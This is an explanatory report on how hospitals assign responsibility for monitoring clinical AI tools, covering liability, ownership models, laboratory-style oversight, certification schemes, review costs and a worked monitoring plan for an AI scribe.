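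Monitoring clinical AI can prevent injuries and the legal claims that follow. Not knowing about a fault is also a poor defence when a careful hospital would have looked for it. A reviewer can detect a tripled error rate with a few hundred notes, so a hospital would have trouble arguing that the fault was impossible to find. That argument will become harder to make as more hospitals monitor their systems.

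Measured error rates may help in court too. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 adults to judge a fictional radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In the version about a brain bleed, 56.3% sided with the patient when no AI was used, and 72.9% did when AI had flagged the bleed. When participants also learned how often the AI's flags were wrong, the figure fell to 48.8%. The participants read only short descriptions, far less than the weeks of evidence jurors may hear. Still, to explain to a jury why a radiologist overruled the software, a hospital needs to know the software's error rate, preferably on the hospital's own patients.

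Most of the legal risk that monitoring adds comes from finding a fault and not acting on it, so a hospital is most exposed if it makes someone responsible for monitoring its AI without giving them the authority to act on what they find. No study appears to have compared claims against hospitals that monitor their AI with claims against those that don't, so it is unknown whether monitoring raises or lowers liability overall.

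Deleting records or never creating them is also risky. Under the new EU directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once a patient has made a plausible case, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. US courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence when it should expect a lawsuit. Routine deletion under a reasonable policy is usually lawful before that point, but a vendor that has deleted every recording can no longer prove that its transcript was right.

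## Ways hospitals assign the work and pay for it

Whoever reviews an AI system's outputs needs the power to act on what they find, or the findings only add to the hospital's legal risk. Hospitals can give the job to one person for each tool, a central team, a committee, the vendor, or a service that several hospitals share. The usual differences are these:

| Arrangement | Who reviews | What they can see | Can they switch the system off? | When a reviewer leaves |
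|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner for each tool | A clinician or manager who knows the work | The hospital's outputs and outcomes for that tool | Yes, if the job description says so | Review stops unless there is a deputy |
| Central assurance team | Analysts and clinicians who cover many tools | Data from all the tools, but less of the daily work | Often they can only recommend it | Colleagues carry on |
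| Committee | Members, from reports that others prepare | Summaries | Usually, at the next meeting | Someone fills the seat but may not know the history |
| Vendor | The vendor's staff | Versions and outputs at every customer, but few patient outcomes | Yes, for all customers at once | The vendor replaces them, but monitoring ends with the contract |
| Shared registry or regional service | Outside analysts | Whatever the member hospitals send | No, they can only warn members | The service continues while members pay for it |

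When hospitals name someone as the owner of an AI tool, they have to tell that person explicitly what the duty involves. In *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, most physicians saw themselves as users, and many assumed that the hospital or the manufacturer had already dealt with quality control. A doctor made owner without being told this may assume the same.

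One person seldom has all the skills needed to monitor a clinical AI model. *AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, reports that some organisations share responsibility for each model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. This arrangement provides the skills but could leave no one clearly responsible. It would be safer to make the clinical lead answerable for the model and have the other two report problems to that person.

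A committee can ask questions that the people closest to a model have missed. IHI describes a model that predicted which patients with heart failure would return to hospital. The data science team found that its AUC exceeded the usual standard, but the oversight committee asked how often the model was right when it flagged a patient as high-risk, and learned that most of those flags were wrong. However, a committee that meets monthly can't read 100 notes a week, and may take four weeks to decide what to do about a fault that begins the day after a meeting. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* gives the committee the more suitable job of assigning an accountable owner to each tool and requiring a rollback plan before launch for the riskier ones.

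Large hospitals can combine a central team with local staff. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, proposes a chief health AI officer who vets new models, monitors existing ones and phases out those that perform poorly. Other staff would check how clinicians use the tools at the point of care, much as clinical pharmacists check the use of drugs.

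The vendor could detect some faults faster than any hospital, because it can see a jump in clinicians' edits across all its customers on the day of an update. It can also restore the previous version for every customer, while a hospital can usually only stop using the tool. But the vendor has a commercial reason to play down a fault.

Hospitals can also divide authority over a tool. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* distinguishes the powers to authorise, monitor, modify, pause and withdraw it. An owner could be allowed to pause the tool immediately, while only the committee could withdraw it permanently. Restricting a tool's use is sometimes better than switching it off. In the Royal College of Radiologists' illustration of the child whose scan waited hours to be read despite a brain bleed, the department kept the AI for adults and moved every child's head CT to the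 top of the reading list.

### The clinical laboratory model

US law already makes one person answerable for accuracy in a hospital's laboratory. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) set the conditions that laboratories must meet to be certified to test human specimens. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, a laboratory that introduces a new test must verify it locally before reporting patients' results, even if the FDA has cleared it. The laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of results it can report.

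eCFR's *Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities* covers laboratories that run complex tests. The director must set up quality control that identifies failures as they occur, employ enough qualified staff and specify everyone's duties in writing. The director can delegate tasks but remains responsible for them. The laboratory must also join a proficiency testing programme, in which an outside body sends samples and compares the laboratory's answers with the expected ones. If a test stops performing properly, the director must ensure that staff correct the problem and don't report patients' results in the meantime.

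For example, a technician might start the day by running a control sample with a known glucose level of 100 through the analyser. The machine gives 112, which is outside the laboratory's accepted range of 94 to 106. The technician holds back patients' results, recalibrates the machine and runs the control again. The laboratory can find the fault this way without waiting for a patient to be harmed or a doctor to notice odd results.

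Much of this would work for AI, with some important limits:

| Laboratory practice | Equivalent for AI | Limit of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Verify each new test locally | Test the tool in shadow mode before go-live | Scribes have no agreed measure of accuracy to match |
| Run control samples | Regularly run a fixed set of scans or recordings through the tool | This can reveal a change in the software but not in the patients |
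| Take part in proficiency testing | An outside body sends the same cases to many hospitals | Hospitals with the same version may all make the same mistake |
| Keep different lots of a test kit separate | Label each output with the model version | The vendor may change the model without saying so |
| Hold back results when a test fails | Suspend the tool | A scribe's draft reaches the clinician without passing through a reviewer |
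| Make the director answerable | Appoint a named owner | The owner may have no control over the vendor's model |

The most serious limit is that a hospital's AI owner may have only a contract and a support telephone number, while a laboratory director supervises the staff and equipment that produce the results. Laboratories can also include quality control in the price of a test, but hospitals usually can't bill for a scribe's draft or a sepsis score. And a laboratory can lose its certificate if it fails to meet the conditions, whereas a US hospital doesn't need an equivalent certificate to use AI.

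Daniel Herman, a pathologist who directs a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital, supports the CLIA model. In Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, he attributes its success to an accountable director and constant verification. CLIA also requires less oversight for lower-risk tests, so simple ones such as pregnancy tests get much less than cancer screening. Herman would extend some responsibility to the companies that host clinical AI, as CLIA does to commercial laboratories. This would address the problem of control better than copying the director's role alone.

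An opinion article in The Pathologist argues that hospitals misclassify clinical AI as an IT project and judge it mainly by adoption and efficiency. *Artificial Intelligence in Laboratory Medicine*, a policy brief, proposes that laboratories become partners in governing AI across healthcare. Laboratory specialists would gain influence from these proposals, but they also have long experience with a problem that AI teams are only beginning to face. *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine* (Herman and Reece, 2024) also draws warnings from laboratory regulation, whose balance between safety and innovation it describes as fragile. None of these proposals shows that hospitals with such oversight catch more AI errors.

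### Working examples

Mount Sinai Health System in New York has more than 100 AI applications in use, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. It developed about a third of them itself. An independent assurance lab tests the higher-risk tools for performance, bias and unintended harm before launch, and monitors them afterwards. The lab makes recommendations to a separate governance team, so the testers do not decide whether a tool launches.

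Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and is adding 12 or more a month. It used to track them with Word documents, spreadsheets and vendors' reports, which made the tools hard to compare. It has since worked with the company Signal 1 on a platform that combines the inventory, approvals and monitoring. Staff at first chose the data connections and measures for each tool from scratch, but now they start with a standard set for each type of AI and add to it.

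Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, said that adding tools to the monitoring module took roughly six to eight weeks. If each tool takes that long, Inova would need to prepare about 17 to 22 tools at once to keep pace with new arrivals. Mount Sinai is testing the same platform, beginning with four very different technologies. It was about six weeks into the project when TechTarget interviewed its staff.

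The executives' statements vary in how much they establish:

| Hospital | What it counted | What it estimated or hopes for |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | More than 100 live uses, about a third developed in-house | That the platform will match its existing checks with less staff time |
| Inova | About 70 features, with 12 or more added a month | That standard measures cover about 95% of what monitoring a tool usually needs |

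Neither hospital reported how many faults its reviewers found, how long the faults lasted or how many tools it suspended. These figures would be a much better measure of the quality of review than the number of tools on a platform. Inova also helped develop the product, so it has an interest in the product's success. Still, both hospitals have people whose job includes monitoring, which is more than the interview studies found at many academic centres.

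The American College of Radiology, the professional body for US radiologists, offers a shared registry called Assess-AI. Participating departments send in the AI's results along with information from the scans and the radiologists' reports, and can compare their figures with other sites'. A department could learn, for example, that its AI disagrees with radiologists twice as often as the same product does elsewhere. But if radiologists at every site relied too much on the AI, the comparison wouldn't reveal it. The registry's launch also doesn't show that it works. Revealing a fault before any member noticed it would be evidence that it does.

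The Royal College of Radiologists has a simpler registry that records which AI tools British departments use. A department that finds a fault can look up others with the same tool and warn them. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) proposes using the association's network of hospital registries for similar work on AI. This could be valuable for predictive models because such registries already collect patients' outcomes, but the paper reports no results from this use.

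### Guidance and certification

The Royal College of Radiologists advises each department to make one person responsible for monitoring AI and regularly updating the clinical director. That person's first task is to make an inventory. Since October 2024, British regulations have required one for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as x-rays and CT scans. It must list the company, the product, the current version, and the years the department installed the product and that version. The college suggests including other AI devices too.

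The designated individual then monitors whether staff use the tool as intended, whether it processes all the relevant images promptly and whether its findings are accurate. The college also suggests questions to ask vendors, such as who produces the surveillance data when one company makes the model and another runs the platform. The guidance doesn't specify how many hours the individual should get or give that person the power to suspend a tool. It also excludes large language model tools, so a hospital can't rely on it for an AI scribe.

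In the United States, the main guidance is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. CHAI (2025) announced it on 17 September 2025. It recommends that hospitals designate one or more people with technical expertise to lead the use of AI, name those responsible for monitoring, and keep the governing board informed. It also recommends that hospitals agree on monitoring duties with vendors during contracting and set up a channel for each side to warn the other about updates and faults.

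The guidance advises more frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions and periodic checks for those that help with documentation. It also advises hospitals to start by considering how close a tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong. By that test, a scribe that can put a wrong dose in the record needs frequent review, although a hospital could read the advice on documentation tools as allowing a check once a year.

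The Joint Commission turned this work into a voluntary certification in June 2026. The certification is open to US hospitals and health systems and covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. It certifies the organisation, not its AI products. Assessors may look for written policies on permitted uses and a plan for addressing bias, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

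In August 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification. Joel Klein, its chief digital and information officer, describes the assessment in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor used "tracers", choosing a tool from the inventory and asking to see everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, the data the hospital had used to evaluate the tool, the launch process and the risk assessment. The assessor then asked users whether and how they used the tool.

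It is harder to pass a tracer than a questionnaire with paperwork alone, because the assessor can compare a policy with what a nurse says. The assessor could also ask who looked at a tool's outputs last month, which could settle the question the federal survey left open. Klein doesn't mention such a question or any error rates after go-live, although he was giving examples rather than a full list.

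The three schemes require different evidence of review:

| Scheme | Evidence that someone reviews outputs | What a hospital could still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Radiologists | A designated individual, an inventory, audits against a reference standard and regular reports to the clinical director | A set sample size, protected time and any cover for scribes |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Named responsible parties, regular testing, a dashboard and a process for reporting errors | A minimum interval or an acceptable error rate |
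| Joint Commission certification | Documents and interviews that trace a tool from contract to daily use | Proof that the tool is accurate, since the scheme doesn't certify products |

All three are voluntary, except for the British inventory. Hospitals can also seek an AI accreditation that URAC, a rival US accreditor, introduced in 2025. A promotional article in HIT Consultant (2025) calls it the first comprehensive one.

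### What review costs

Few hospitals have published how much staff time they spend reviewing AI. The best-known figure comes from Stanford, where auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, chief data scientist Nigam Shah told KFF Health News. That is about three hours a week, so much of that period was probably spent waiting for data or colleagues.

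At Stanford's rate of 57.5 hours per model, a hospital with nine AI uses would need about 520 hours to audit them all once, or a little under a third of one person's working year. Auditing Mount Sinai's 100 uses would take 5,750 hours, or a year's work for about three people. Auditing Inova's 12 new features a month would occupy between four and five people full-time. These estimates are probably too high for simple tools, which need a less thorough audit, but they don't include the time needed to monitor each tool after its audit.

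The cost of continuous review is easier to estimate for the scribe that produces 5,000 notes a week. Reading the weekly sample of 100 notes takes about ten hours. If the owner and an analyst spend another five hours between them, the total is 15 hours a week, or 780 a year. At an assumed $100 an hour, the review costs $78,000 a year, or 30 cents for each note the scribe produces.

Comparing several products before buying one can cost even more. KFF Health News describes a Yale study of six systems that warn when patients are deteriorating, which required a supercomputer to process data for several days. The study found very large differences between the products. A hospital that skips such a comparison may save money at first but then pay for years to monitor a poor tool.

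Shah has also asked whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by a hypothetical 20%. Thirty cents a note is far below that, but a hospital with dozens of tools could not give each one this much attention. IHI recommends monitoring higher-risk tools more intensively. It suggests that every hospital at least set how often it monitors each tool, which measures staff must report, and what result triggers a decision on whether to keep the tool.

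### Small and rural hospitals

The number of notes reviewers need to read depends on the error rate, not the size of the hospital. A rural hospital with 250 scribe notes a week would therefore need the same 100-note sample to detect a doubling of errors as quickly as the large hospital. The $78,000 cost would be $6 per note there, compared with 30 cents at the large hospital. According to The Regulatory Review, Price makes the general point that local governance takes substantial expertise, infrastructure and staff. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, went further and said he didn't believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

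Some advice for smaller organisations is more about AI policy than about reviewing outputs. CHCANYS (2026), the association of community health centres in New York State, presents a version of CHAI's governance advice for its members. Its first steps on AI policy are to list the AI tools in use, draft an acceptable use policy and identify a policy owner, such as a chief AI officer. These steps are sensible and inexpensive, but a small clinic is unlikely to have a chief AI officer, and the policy owner doesn't necessarily review any of the tools' outputs.

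Small hospitals could share reviewers instead. If 20 hospitals with 250 notes a week used the same scribe, a joint service could read five notes from each for $3,900 per hospital a year. It would notice a vendor update that doubled errors everywhere as quickly as a large hospital would. It would be almost useless for detecting a fault at a single site, such as a poor microphone, because doubling the error rate there would raise the overall rate only from 1% to 1.05%. Each hospital would still need someone to watch for missing drafts and follow up on complaints.

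Hospitals could also share an AI owner, and laboratory law offers a precedent. One person may direct up to five laboratories, but must visit each at least twice a year, document the visits and be available for consultation between them. Five rural hospitals could appoint a shared owner on similar terms, with a deputy at each who can suspend a tool. This would give them more expertise than any of them could afford alone, though the owner would know less about each hospital's daily work.

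### Who should pay when the vendor benefits

A hospital that finds a fault in a vendor's product improves it for every other customer, so if 100 hospitals use the same scribe, each has a reason to leave the reviewing to the others. Suppose finding faults early is worth $10,000 a year to each hospital, mostly in time that clinicians would otherwise spend on corrections. No hospital would spend $78,000 on review to gain $10,000, even though the 100 hospitals together would gain $1 million. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $780.

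The vendor is well placed to collect that money through its licence fees. It also benefits directly, because it can use reviewed errors to test and improve the product. A hospital that owns its feedback, as in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample clauses, could ask for a lower fee in exchange for a monthly set of reviewed errors with patients' identities removed. The contract would set out how the vendor may use them.

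There are good arguments against making the vendor pay for all of the review. It would probably pass on the cost, and if it chose the reviewers, it could favour those who found few errors. Hospitals also cause some faults themselves, for example by changing a laboratory code or sending incomplete data. It is probably fairest for vendors to fund a shared review of each version, with reviewers chosen by the hospitals, and for each hospital to pay for checks of its own data and use of the tool.

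Vendors' fees won't help much with models that a hospital builds itself, or where a small hospital has no bargaining power. Public money or insurers could pay for review in those cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Laboratory Medicine* recommends sustainable reimbursement, along with external quality assessment and independent validation. Paying for each AI output would encourage hospitals to use more AI whether or not anyone reviewed the outputs, so a payer would do better to pay only when there is evidence of review.

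### A worked assignment for one AI scribe

The hospital in the earlier example has 5,000 scribe notes a week, and 1% of the drafts normally contain a serious error. It appoints a practising physician as the named owner, frees half a day of that physician's week for the role, and appoints a deputy with the same powers. Its contract, agreed before go-live, gives it access to transcripts, original drafts and version labels, and requires the vendor to offer each update to some of the clinicians first. The thresholds below are examples based on the earlier calculations, and a hospital should adjust them to its own baseline.

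| Task | Person | Interval | Threshold | Escalation | Authority to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count recordings that produced no draft | IT analyst | Daily | Twice the usual share | Owner and vendor on the same day | Owner, for the affected departments |
| Compare 100 random drafts with their transcripts and signed notes | Two trained clinical reviewers | Weekly | Cumulative-sum total of 4 | Owner within one working day, who orders a further 240 drafts | Owner, for the whole hospital |
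| Read 240 drafts from a new version | The same reviewers | Within a week of each update | Six serious errors | Vendor and chief medical officer on the same day | Owner, who can also stop the update from spreading |
| Read 100 drafts from a patient group at higher risk of errors | The same reviewers | Every three months | Four serious errors | Owner, then the AI committee | Owner, for that group |
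| Correct serious errors in signed notes | The clinician who signed | Within one working day | Any serious error | Patient safety team, if the error may have affected care | Owner, if the same error keeps appearing |
| Report results, missed checks and unresolved faults | Owner | Every three months | Any check missed twice in a row | Chief medical officer and AI committee | Chief medical officer |

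The threshold of six serious errors in 240 drafts balances the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing a real rise in errors. If the new version still makes serious errors in 1% of drafts, the reviewers will find six or more only about 3.5% of the time. If the rate has risen to 3%, they will do so about 73% of the time. If they miss a rise in this check, they may still catch it in the weekly sample. Each update requires about 20 extra hours of reading, so the hospital has a reason to prefer a few well-tested updates to many small ones.

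The owner can suspend the scribe for up to three days without anyone's approval. By then the chief medical officer must confirm or end the suspension and record why. Clinicians write or dictate their own notes in the meantime. This is inconvenient but less risky than switching off a sepsis alert that staff have come to depend on, so the owner of a sepsis model would need a more cautious rule. Before the scribe can restart after a serious fault, the vendor has to explain the cause, and the reviewers have to read another 240 drafts and find fewer than six serious errors.

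If the owner leaves, the deputy takes over the same day, and the hospital has 30 days to appoint a new deputy. If both posts are empty for 30 days, the hospital suspends the AI scribe. Clinicians may object to losing a useful tool because of a vacancy, and their complaints would go to an executive who could fill the post.
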